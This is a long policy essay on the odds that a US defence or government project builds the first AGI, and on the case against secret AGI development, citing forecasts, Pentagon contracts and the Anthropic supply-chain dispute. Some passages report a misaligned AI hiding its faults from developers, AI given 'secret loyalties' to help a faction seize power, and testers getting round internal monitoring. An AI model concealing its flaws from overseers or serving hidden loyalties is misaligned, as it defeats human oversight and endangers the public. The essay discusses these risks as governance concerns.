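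States can misjudge how far along they are, as the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, did in the 1980s. Its Strategic Computing Initiative ran from 1983 to 1993 and cost about $1 billion. Japan had announced an ambitious computing project, which American officials saw as a threat to their country's technological lead. DARPA wanted machines that could see, hear, speak and think like a person. It planned to combine work on chips, computer design and software into one system, much as Apollo had combined the parts of a moon mission. By 1985 it was funding 92 projects at 60 institutions, half of them in industry.

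By the late 1980s the initiative was clearly going to fall short, and a new head of the responsible office cut its AI funding heavily. Levin and Maas conclude that DARPA had wrongly believed it was on the runway. The work still produced useful results, including vehicles that could find their own way over land and a logistics planning tool that the armed forces used in the 1991 Gulf War. The initiative is the closest American precedent for a defence-led AGI project, and it was not secret, since newspapers were reporting on it in its first year.

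Levin and Maas thought that the field was probably still short of the runway. They cited a survey that had found several dozen AGI projects around the world, but no AI laboratory had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding. They reasoned that rich technology companies would be investing far more if AGI were within reach. Those companies now are investing far more, which by this test is a sign that they believe the field has reached the runway, though they could be wrong, as DARPA was.

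Levin and Maas expected a state to pay for the final sprint to AGI. They roughly defined a Manhattan-scale effort as one with 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which no company could have afforded in 2020. Ten times what Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026 would be $2.2 trillion a year, or about 7 per cent of American GDP, and it is hard to imagine Congress spending that much in peacetime.

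They also allowed that a state might secretly support private companies instead of building its own laboratory, but doubted that this had happened, because the open culture of AI research would have produced persistent rumours. The absence of rumours is weaker evidence now that companies guard their methods more closely, and intelligence agencies have kept leads in cryptography secret before. But a secret effort as large as those of the leading companies would still need enormous numbers of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide.

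### What happened with earlier technologies

The institute's workshop used historical precedents more systematically. Its researchers listed 35 American innovations, sorted them into five classes, and checked how often projects led by the US government had produced them.

| Class | What it contains | Government-led | How AI compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | Inventions that spread through the whole economy | 40% | AI has many uses, and the profits attract companies |
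| Ambitious science and engineering | Difficult things that a serious field was trying to build | 63% | Advanced AI is hard to build, and uncertain rewards can deter companies |
| Dual-use technologies | Inventions with both helpful and harmful uses | 57% | AI interests both armies and businesses |
| Megaprojects | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of GDP | 78% | The first system may be extremely expensive |
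| Past AI systems | Historically significant American models | 23% | Companies built most earlier models and may simply continue |

The answer depends heavily on which class one thinks AI belongs to. The classes are also small. If none of the 35 innovations appeared twice, each class would contain seven on average, so reclassifying one invention would change its class's figure by about 14 percentage points. Many of the classifications are disputable. For example, the Wright brothers built their aeroplane privately, but the government dominated the industry during the Second World War, so whether the aeroplane counts as government-led depends on which stage one compares with AGI.

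The megaproject figure is probably the least useful for AI today. The researchers included this class because a government usually has more money than any single company and is therefore more likely to fund very expensive projects, but each of the four large companies already plans to invest more than 0.1 per cent of GDP in AI in 2026. Past AI systems are the closest match technically, but most cost far too little to interest a president. If every class counted equally, the researchers' statistical tool gave a 59 per cent chance of a government-led project, with a wide range of 21 to 88 per cent.

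### The 34 per cent forecast

The participants' own forecasts were well below 59 per cent. The researchers had listed 82 possible participants and invited 26. Eleven took part, six of them professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had worked at places including the Pentagon, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two big AI companies.

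They met online for three hours and followed a method called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". After some training in forecasting, each participant gave a private estimate with reasons. They then saw one another's anonymous estimates and the data on past innovations. A facilitator from RAND led a discussion of their disagreements, and everyone gave a final estimate. The method does not push people towards a consensus, and the researchers averaged the final estimates.

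The participants were asked to assume that the first AI system to make leading research teams ten times faster would be built in the United States by the end of 2035. On average, they gave a 34 per cent chance that a government-led project would build and acquire it. The policy experts averaged 40 per cent and the forecasters 28 per cent. Participants also gave a range for the probability they thought an ideal forecaster with all the available information would assign. On average, it ran from 11 to 61 per cent.

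The participants thought a consortium was the most likely form, at 14 per cent, because it would let the government use talent from several companies without choosing between them. They gave 9 per cent to a contract with a single company, and 4 per cent each to a government laboratory and to nationalising a company partway through the work. Legal compulsion got 3 per cent, partly because companies are already trying to build such a system. Several participants thought compulsion would become more likely if a military rival developed very advanced AI.

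The main argument for a government-led project was national security, especially the fear that China would catch up. Some participants instead thought the government would play a supporting role, or would acquire the system only once it existed and its importance was obvious. A system that speeds up research might not alarm officials as a new weapon would, so they might act too late.

The precedents and the discussion did not change participants' minds much. Eight of the 11 raised their estimates after seeing the data, but first answers still closely predicted final ones. The 34 per cent is therefore best read as the average of 11 informed opinions that remained far apart. The researchers recruited participants partly through their own professional networks, and another group might have given quite a different average. There is also little evidence on how accurate this method is over a decade.

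### From 34 per cent to 16 per cent

The workshop's participants then gave a 46 per cent chance that the Pentagon or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, if there was one. Four of them reasoned that a project justified by national security would naturally go to a national security agency, and three mentioned the Pentagon's large budget. The case for civilian control rested partly on the Department of Energy's supercomputers and its experience of running national laboratories with private partners.

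Multiplying the two averages gives the chance that the first such system comes from a defence-led project:

0.34 × 0.46 ≈ 0.16, or about 16 per cent.

By the same reasoning, the chance of a civilian government project is about 18 per cent, and the chance of development outside any government-led project is about 66 per cent. The chance of a defence-led project is 21 per cent using the policy experts' figures and 11 per cent using the forecasters'. Using the full range for a government-led project, but keeping the chance of defence control at 46 per cent, it is between 5 and 28 per cent.

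The estimated chance of defence control may be too low. In the data on past innovations, the military or an intelligence agency controlled an average of 77 per cent of the government-led projects. The participants never saw this figure because the researchers had not yet calculated it. Using it would raise the answer from 16 to about 26 per cent, but would also give a lot of weight to projects from the world wars and the Cold War.

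All these figures assume that the system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. If the chance of that is only 70 per cent, the chance of an American defence-led project in that period falls to about 11 per cent. China, and anything after 2035, would need separate estimates.

The forecast also concerns a system that speeds up AI research, which might exist well before AGI. A company could build that system and alarm the government, which could then take control of the work that followed. The workshop's forecast would count this outcome against a government-led project, though it is close to what Aschenbrenner expects. The 16 per cent figure may therefore understate the chance that a defence programme leads the last stage before AGI.

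Even so, the figure seriously weakens the argument that defence programmes will lead and their secrecy will therefore exclude the public. If 16 per cent replaces the combined probability of the first two steps, and the last two keep the illustrative 80 per cent each, the chance that the whole argument holds falls from 41 per cent to about 10 per cent.

### What other forecasters think, and what has changed

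In late October 2026, 97 forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, put the chance that the group behind the first AGI would be part of a government project at 11 per cent. The site's forecast that it would be part of a for-profit company was 87 per cent. The government forecast has barely changed since October 2024, when it was 10 per cent in Metaculus' *Will the research group that is responsible for developing the first AGI* (2021).

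The gap between 11 and 34 per cent looks large, especially as the Metaculus question is not limited to the United States, but the two forecasts may be measuring different things. The government and for-profit figures on Metaculus add up to almost 100 per cent, which suggests that forecasters treat them as alternatives, whereas the workshop's definition of a government-led project could include a private company working under contract. The workshop's figure falls to 8 per cent if one counts only government laboratories and nationalisation. Both groups seem to agree that a company will probably do the work, but that does not settle who will direct it.

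Metaculus forecasters do expect a big national effort at some point. Their median answer to *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* was February 2028. It had been May 2028 in December 2024, when Vox's journalists used the question in a forecasting contest. Their median date for the first general AI system was November 2030. Together with the 11 per cent figure, this suggests that they expect a national project to start before AGI exists but a company to get there first. The launch date may be unreliable, because the early end of the range, July 2026, had already passed. Some of the forecasts were probably out of date, unless many forecasters believed a project had already begun.

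Events since the workshop give reasons both to lower and to raise the 34 per cent estimate. The growth in private spending should lower it, because it has made it much harder for the state to build a rival project. The passage of time should lower it too, because if progress stays fast, the government has fewer years left to start one. But the administration has shown it is willing to intervene in companies and confront an AI developer, which supports a higher estimate. Its request for early access to new models, although voluntary, also gives officials a better chance of noticing an important system before release.

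These changes favour a project run through companies over one run in a government laboratory. The overall chance has probably not moved far from 34 per cent, given how wide the original range was. A law that let officials stop a training run and required the company to hand over the finished model would justify a much larger increase, even if the company stayed privately owned.

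## The case against building AGI in secret

The objection to secrecy applies whether or not a defence programme takes the lead. In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, worries about a company building AGI and telling almost nobody except the White House. Such a project might not count as government-led, because the president could know about the system without controlling its training.

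Kokotajlo guessed that the public usually heard about a new capability three to nine months after it first existed. He expected AGI's developers to stay silent for longer. They would fear a public backlash, faster rivals and being shut down, and they would need fewer staff because AI would do much of the research. He thinks they would bring in the president even if their motives were selfish, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might close it, while one who had already agreed to protect it from Chinese spies would probably see the whistleblower as a traitor.

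He allows that secrecy might prove impossible, for instance if the system had to learn from millions of customers.

### Who checks the system

Kokotajlo expects that only a few dozen people would be responsible for making the system trustworthy and judging whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them could leak information.

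This matters most if the system hides its own faults. Developers can find and fix most failures, but a very capable misaligned system, meaning one with the wrong goals, might try to stop them from noticing, and one such failure could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that the people in charge believe is safe. His probabilities for the kinds of failure are of little help, because they add up to 95 per cent and include two categories that he never defines.

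He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem, but does not show how he reached that range. There is better evidence that outsiders find things insiders miss. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how an employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers also found ways round unreleased safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies then strengthened.

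These testers all had private access, though, so their success is better evidence for outside scrutiny than for public scrutiny. A classified project could give clearances to people like them. But a project that regards every extra person as a possible leak will clear few of them, and it can ignore their findings without anyone outside knowing.

### Who chooses its goals

Many of the decisions that Kokotajlo lists are political, and knowing how to train an AI system doesn't give anyone special authority to make them. They include whom the system should obey if the company and the government disagree, whether it should lie for the greater good, whether it should alert the public if its controllers become corrupt, and whether the company's publicity staff may use it against critics.

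Kokotajlo accepts that the same few people would probably still make the decisions in an open project. But outsiders could argue before those decisions were final, and legislators could pass a law if they disliked them. In a secret project, even well-meaning leaders might be tempted to hold on to power. Kokotajlo imagines some who fear prosecution for earlier reckless decisions and ask their AI how to avoid it.

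In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues that the decision to build AGI is so momentous and irreversible that it belongs to humanity as a whole. On this view, a secret project would wrong people even if it turned out to be safe. Humanity has no procedure for making such a decision, though, and democracies do let elected leaders decide some grave matters in private. But voters usually know roughly what powers they have given those leaders, and with a secret project they would not.

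### Why hidden models leave policy behind

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord explains how secrecy could delay the public's response. He starts with a way to improve models inside a company. Developers give a model more computing power for each problem so that it finds better answers, train a new model to reach those answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model. Google DeepMind used this method to train a program to play the board game Go. Within three days, the program won 100 games to nil against the earlier version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

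Ord does not know whether the method would work as well for language models. If it did, a company could develop several generations of models without releasing any. The public and policymakers could not try the best systems, so their views on which policies were reasonable would not change. He expects this would lead to weaker regulation, then a greater shock when the company finally released a model.

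The history of ChatGPT fits this account. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) cites an Anthropic employee who said the company had an equally capable model in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The impact of that release seems to have surprised everyone, according to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*. If the employee was right, the existence of such a model had little effect on public debate until people could use one.

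Companies can also report what a model does before outsiders try it. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic published detailed test results for its Mythos model before release, including a large jump in hacking ability. Publishing such results is better than publishing nothing, but the developer chooses which ones to publish, and a test score may persuade fewer people than an hour of using the model.

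In a state project, officials could use the model themselves, so their views might change quickly. The executive branch could then change its policy substantially while Congress and the public were still debating much weaker systems.

### One project or several

Centralisation and secrecy are separate issues in AGI development, since a single national project could publish its test results and several companies could each keep a system secret. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is mainly about the number of projects, but much of its analysis also applies to secrecy.

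A single project would end the race between Western companies, although teams within it might still compete. It would also end some useful competition, because rival companies have reasons to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. Regulation might curb the companies' worst shortcuts without a merger.

Pooling computing power in one project might give the United States a longer lead over China, and so more time to pause before building superintelligence. But Forethought points out that China might centralise its own work in response, or blockade Taiwan to slow the American project. A large project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive. And politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might find it hard to use the lead to slow down.

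A single project would probably be harder to steal from than several, because it would have fewer security systems that could fail and could draw on the government's best defences. But everything worth stealing would be in one place, so foreign states would have more reason to attack, perhaps before the defences were ready. A big enough project could also have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought concludes that centralising is more likely to keep model weights from less capable thieves than from China, which has great resources and would want them most.

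A single project would have a clearer effect on power. It would face no Western rival with similar systems, have less need to sell access to its own, and work more closely with the government. Forethought worries that such a project could more easily give its AI "secret loyalties", so that the AI would appear to serve the public but help one person or faction seize control. If there were several projects, experts at rival companies would have the skill and the motive to expose this.

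Secrecy would increase the risk that a few people use AGI to seize power. If only the project uses a model, outsiders cannot test it for suspicious behaviour as they can a released one. An attempted coup with soldiers needs many people, any of whom might talk, but a few people with privileged access could make a model secretly loyal to them in advance. In a classified project, most of the colleagues who might notice could not legally tell anyone outside.

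Forethought's best guess, in what it calls a rough research note, is that centralisation is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power. The paper argues that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. It acknowledges that its own conclusion could be wrong if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulation failed to restrain competing companies, or if China had too few chips to keep up. It also puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which is lower than many of the authors' colleagues put it. Someone more worried about misalignment, as Kokotajlo is, might accept more concentrated power in return for a slower and more careful project. Kokotajlo still opposes secrecy, because he thinks it increases the risks from both misalignment and concentrated power.

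### Does the case for racing defeat itself?

Advocates of a state project usually reply that the country has no choice, because a rival will otherwise get there first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument two beliefs behind this reply: that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that anyone who holds both beliefs should be afraid to race.

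To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, the United States would have to be able to defeat its nuclear deterrent, so China or Russia would see an American AGI project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the project finished. Such an advantage would also require AI to improve faster than rivals could copy it, which would leave very little time to learn how to control it. A system that could defeat foreign armies could also give its controllers the same superiority at home. Katzke and Futerman expect a racing state to build such a system "quickly, in secret, and without public input".

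Katzke and Futerman doubt that a government could avoid a rival's attack by hiding its AGI project, because energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal it. They also argue that if spies can get in, rivals will steal the work and keep up, and if spies can't, rivals may attack. But these are not the only possibilities, because partial security could slow theft without leaving war as a rival's only option.

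They model the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint if the other holds back but prefers to race if the other races. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 points to each country and a mutual race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. If *p* is the chance that the other country holds back, then:

- restraint is worth 10*p* on average
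- racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*

Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent. Cooperation looks easy here because winning alone is worth only 2 points. If it were worth 9, restraint would be better only if *p* were above 50 per cent. If it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. The points are illustrative, and a government that expected to win safely would assign very different ones.

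Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing makes sense. The United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, which it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would therefore race. But the example omits two dangers that Katzke and Futerman themselves identify, war and dictatorship at home. If racing also carried an independent 15 per cent chance of either, its total risk would rise to 23.5 per cent, and restraint would be safer.

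Their conclusion does not follow from the two beliefs alone. The beliefs strengthen the case against racing, but they also strengthen the case against letting a rival win, and which case is stronger depends on how likely each outcome is. Given these beliefs, though, an advocate such as Aschenbrenner cannot consistently treat superintelligence as overwhelmingly powerful when China has it and an American project as an ordinary defence programme.

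The belief in a decisive advantage may be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Others think that spies would soon erase any lead. Either possibility weakens the reason to race but may not remove the danger of war. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quicker to fire in a crisis.

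Kokotajlo thinks developers could keep AGI secret, whereas Katzke and Futerman think a project could not stay hidden, but they mostly have different audiences in mind. Kokotajlo expects Chinese intelligence to find out while the American public does not. Secrecy would then deny the public its rightful say and still fail to hide the project from China, the rival it was meant to stop. Foreign spies might learn less than he assumes, because satellite images of a data centre don't show what its models can do, and one more large data centre reveals little when companies are building so many. Katzke and Futerman admit that detection would become harder if developers could train such a system with less computing power or across several sites.

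### Publishing the facts but not the know-how

Kokotajlo once thought the drawbacks of openness outweighed its benefits, because he feared that announcing progress towards AGI would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. This argument is more convincing for China than for criminals or smaller companies, which lack a great power's intelligence service and so would gain more from a published training method. He therefore proposes a compromise in which the public knows what the systems can do and why their makers think they are safe, and scientists can study them, but terrorists cannot get the weights.

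Even within safety research, it is sometimes hard to decide what to share and what to keep secret. In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio says that sharing general ways to evaluate risks would make everyone safer. But he adds that better predictions of harm also require more capable AI, so sharing that work could raise the risks. He is open to developing frontier AI mostly "under a secured governmental umbrella", though he warns that racing would endanger both democracy and human control.

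Charnock and colleagues suggest that a company could tell the public that the models it uses internally write code and produce training data. It would tell only regulators or trusted outsiders which stages of training the models affect and how much they do without supervision. Some plain facts also need care, because news that a company had moved much of its computing power to internal research could prompt its rivals to speed up, and a detailed account of its safeguards could help the AI get round them. Charnock and colleagues think summaries, short delays and private reports to regulators would deal with most of these problems.

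### What classification adds to company secrecy

Companies already use powerful systems before announcing them. According to Stix and colleagues, OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, and finished Voice Engine, which generates speech, more than a year before making it public. Redwood Research reports that the company also kept o1, an early reasoning model, secret for ten months. Acharya and Delaney report in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, it was holding back another model that had reached gold-medal level on the world's most prestigious mathematics contest.

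Companies may have more reason to withhold their systems as those systems improve. Stix and colleagues argue that a company could gain more from using a model that can replace AI researchers internally than from selling it, because rivals could then use it too. Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, may never release its earlier systems. If progress speeds up, the same delay before release will also hide a larger gap in ability between internal and public systems.

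Internal models can also be more dangerous than the public versions. Companies often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, for their own research, according to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026). An internal system might also be able to change the company's code or start training runs. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use and require companies to send regulators confidential quarterly risk summaries. But Kwon and Casper found that neither law requires companies to hand over the test data behind these summaries or provides for an independent check of them.

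The objection to secrecy applies to companies today, and Stix and colleagues expect many of the same concerns to remain if companies merge with a government project. Classification would add to these concerns. Redwood Research thinks competition now pushes companies to release most models fairly soon after finishing them. A single state project would have no customers to win, so a delay of months before release could become permanent.

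People inside the project would also find it harder to speak out. An employee who reveals a company's secret model risks being fired and sued, but someone who reveals classified information can go to prison. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers at AI companies, but as a state law, it would probably do little for someone accused of leaking federal secrets. Kokotajlo adds that a White House involved in the project could help discredit whistleblowers.

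On the other hand, a classified project would have to answer to the president and probably to a few members of Congress. These officials currently have no guarantee of knowing what companies do with their internal models, so they might learn more under a classified project, even though everyone else would learn less.

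## What defence and intelligence agencies are doing with frontier AI

As of early December 2026, no public evidence shows an American defence or intelligence agency building its own frontier model. The agencies buy models from companies, adapt them and run them on secret networks. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, describes the government as one of the largest customers for a technology that it did not design and could not reproduce. Vinh Nguyen, who wrote that part, was the first chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's eavesdropping and code-breaking agency. He could not disclose a secret programme if he knew of one, but his description fits official policy.

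In June 2026, President Trump told agencies to get the most advanced commercial AI models from several suppliers and adapt them to their needs (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). Agencies may develop AI themselves where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. That permission is broad enough to cover a frontier model, but the memorandum doesn't order or fund one.

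Trump also told the agencies to close the gap between the AI available to the public and the AI available to their own staff. This suggests that most of those staff had worse tools than an ordinary subscriber. It is some evidence that the agencies don't have a secret model better than the public ones, though a small secret project would not share its model with ordinary staff. The published policy is incomplete, because Trump ordered a classified annex to follow within 90 days.

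### Buying finished models

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined maximum of $800 million is less than half a day's worth of the capital spending that the four biggest technology companies plan for 2026. The contracts gave the Pentagon the use of models and some help in adapting them. They fail the first test of a government-led project because they gave the Pentagon no say over when a company started or stopped a training run. They also fail the second, because the Pentagon paid to use the models without acquiring them.

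Around 1 May 2026 the Pentagon went further and reached agreements with seven companies, or eight by some counts, to use their AI on classified networks. Because these networks are closed to the outside, a copy of the model has to run inside them, which brings the government closer to holding the finished model. Under the June memorandum, no company may be able to switch off, degrade or materially alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on without the government's approval. A contract that fully met this condition might pass the second test, since the government could keep using its copy even if the company objected. It would still fail the first, because the company had already decided to train the model and finished training it.

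A defence agency may also see new models before the public does. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the testing under Trump's June early-access order as voluntary and run by the NSA. The June memorandum also offers willing companies threat intelligence, help vetting staff and better protection for their data centres. This is much of the help RAND thought companies would need against the most capable spies, and the companies can accept it without giving up control of their models.

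### The dispute that left Anthropic out

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much the armed forces depend on suppliers they do not control. According to the company's court petition, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in March 2025 under a special usage policy for government, and six months later insisted on having it for all lawful uses. The company says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. A Pentagon official quoted in Thubron's *Anthropic says it will sue Pentagon over supply chain risk label* replied that a vendor must not "insert itself into the chain of command" by restricting lawful uses.

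In late February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ended Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, and on 4 March he formally labelled the company a supply chain risk, which stops defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The government had typically applied the label to companies with ties to foreign adversaries, such as Huawei, according to the Associated Press' *What to know about the clash between the Pentagon and Anthropic* (2026). Trump told most agencies to stop using Claude at once but gave the Pentagon six months. The Pentagon needed the time because Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which helps officers identify targets, and the armed forces had reportedly used Claude during strikes on Iran. The Hans India's *Pentagon Flags Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* described Claude as the only custom AI platform deeply integrated into classified networks at that time.

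The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation and found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had enough reason to consider it a security risk to keep Claude in its systems, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The law in that case covers suppliers who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority took "manipulate" to include simply operating or controlling it, so Anthropic's motives did not matter.

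Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider, arguing that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably hear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

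If the ruling stands, the government will be able to put strong pressure on AI companies without owning them. Anthropic says the label has already cost it billions of dollars in business. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected not only to the terms of use but also to "a different policy preference that is baked into the model" through its constitution, the written principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. Threatening to exclude a company over how it trains its models gives the state some influence over the models' values, but this is much less power than the authority to decide whether and when to train them.

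The government turned to OpenAI for a replacement. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts forbid mass domestic surveillance, the direction of autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. These limits sound close to the terms the Pentagon refused to accept from Anthropic. The difference may lie in the exact wording or in who gets to interpret it, but outsiders cannot easily tell which. A freedom-of-information suit to obtain the contract is under way.

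### Training on classified data

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that the Pentagon was planning secure facilities where companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Today's classified systems can read secret documents that a user gives them, but doing so does not change the model. Training would change the model's weights, so what it learned from the documents would become part of it.

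This plan comes closer to a defence-led project than any purchase does, for two reasons. First, a company can train on public text without permission, but it can train on secret intelligence only if the government supplies the data, approves the building and clears the staff, so officials could start or stop the training. Second, the finished weights might reveal secrets, so the company could not sell the model to other customers or take it back to its own laboratory, and the government would almost have to keep it.

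The plan could therefore pass both tests for the military version of a model, and that stage would be defence-led because the Pentagon would hold both powers. However, the company would already have built the general model on its own initiative. Most of a frontier model's power comes from that earlier work, and a few weeks of extra training on intelligence reports would not turn it into AGI. That assessment would change if later training became more important, for example if a model gained important new abilities by practising on real cyber operations that only the government could provide.

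Training on classified data would also make outside scrutiny harder, because the military version of a model might behave differently from the public one that researchers can test. A model trained on secrets may also reveal them to users who are not authorised to see them.

The June memorandum would make such training easier. It directs officials to plan high-security computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", subject to funding, and to set up exchanges where agencies can share data and models. Neither instruction proves that anyone has begun to train on secrets, and agencies could use the same facilities only to run models they had bought.

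### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. It coordinates policy, and Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not work as an AI research laboratory. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the government's personnel office and Michael. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

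Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day deadline. Its findings are therefore due by about 12 February 2027. Most of what outsiders know about the charter comes from the press. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists risks to banks, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water, and biological threats. The report to Trump will also cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation.

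The charter of Trump's AI task force leaves industry as the main manager of AI risk and asks only for improvements that the government can make under its existing powers, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. None of the published accounts mentions authority to halt a training run, acquire a model or build one. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to the White House account in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Democrats such as Representative Lori Trahan have criticised the task force for lacking authorisation from Congress.

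The task force could still change who in government hears about trouble first. Michael leads its committee on "reporting and response", one of three, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*. He will design the system through which laboratories warn the government of breaches, hacks and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's leaders warning companies that they will not tolerate late notification. The leaders have little legal power to enforce this for now, but the charter calls for the task force to consider whether reporting should become a legal duty.

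After Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests, Clayton said in an interview that the government should be informed at each step without holding developers back, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). If that happened, an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official would be among the first to learn of a dangerous advance. Aschenbrenner expects a shock of this kind to prompt the state to intervene, and a reporting system would make officials more likely to notice one in time. The published accounts describe no obligation for them to tell the public.

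So far the task force has mostly followed up the voluntary accord that technology executives signed at the White House in September. On 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed to set deadlines for the accord's four main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies are to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month, but the accord is not binding. The task force's charter allows it to continue beyond 120 days or pass its functions to a government agency. A permanent agency with legal powers could become an important regulator, but it would need much more than incident reports to lead a project.

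### The Pentagon's plans for future AI

Michael also supervises Project Meridian, which Hegseth commissioned on 30 September 2026 to recommend how the United States can keep its military advantage. Its leaders are Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House Speaker Newt Gingrich. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) reports that the document authorising the project has only four paragraphs. The document lists AI alongside robotics, biotechnology and directed-energy weapons, and does not set up a programme to build AGI. Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, due by October 2027, with its own budget and authority to buy equipment. It will be a large customer for drones and other autonomous weapons, most of which do not need anything like general intelligence.

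Meridian could recommend a state AGI project, and the public might not find out. Three watchdog groups sued on 2 November, arguing that Meridian breaks a law requiring federal advisory committees to hold public meetings, open their records and have balanced membership. Musk and Luckey both run companies that sell to the Pentagon, so the groups have good reason to ask who is advising it. On 23 November Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to preserve Meridian's messages, drafts and notes. She called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public", according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The Pentagon had promised to keep the records, but she thought the court would have to trust that promise with no way to check it, as Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*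 reports. She has not yet decided whether Meridian is illegal.

The AI Futures Steering Committee, which Congress required in section 1535 of the defence act, deals with AGI more directly. It has to forecast which technologies could lead to AGI, assess what adversaries are doing, and draft a policy for how the Pentagon should evaluate, adopt and control such systems. Congress did not tell it to build or acquire an AGI system. Its report is due less than two weeks before the task force's. If the Pentagon has decided it wants an AGI project, the public part of the committee's report is the most likely place for it to say so.

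### The Genesis Mission

The largest publicly known American effort to train AI inside government is the Genesis Mission, a civilian programme that Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and put under the Department of Energy. The department is to connect its national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data, use them to train models for science, and build AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate parts of research.

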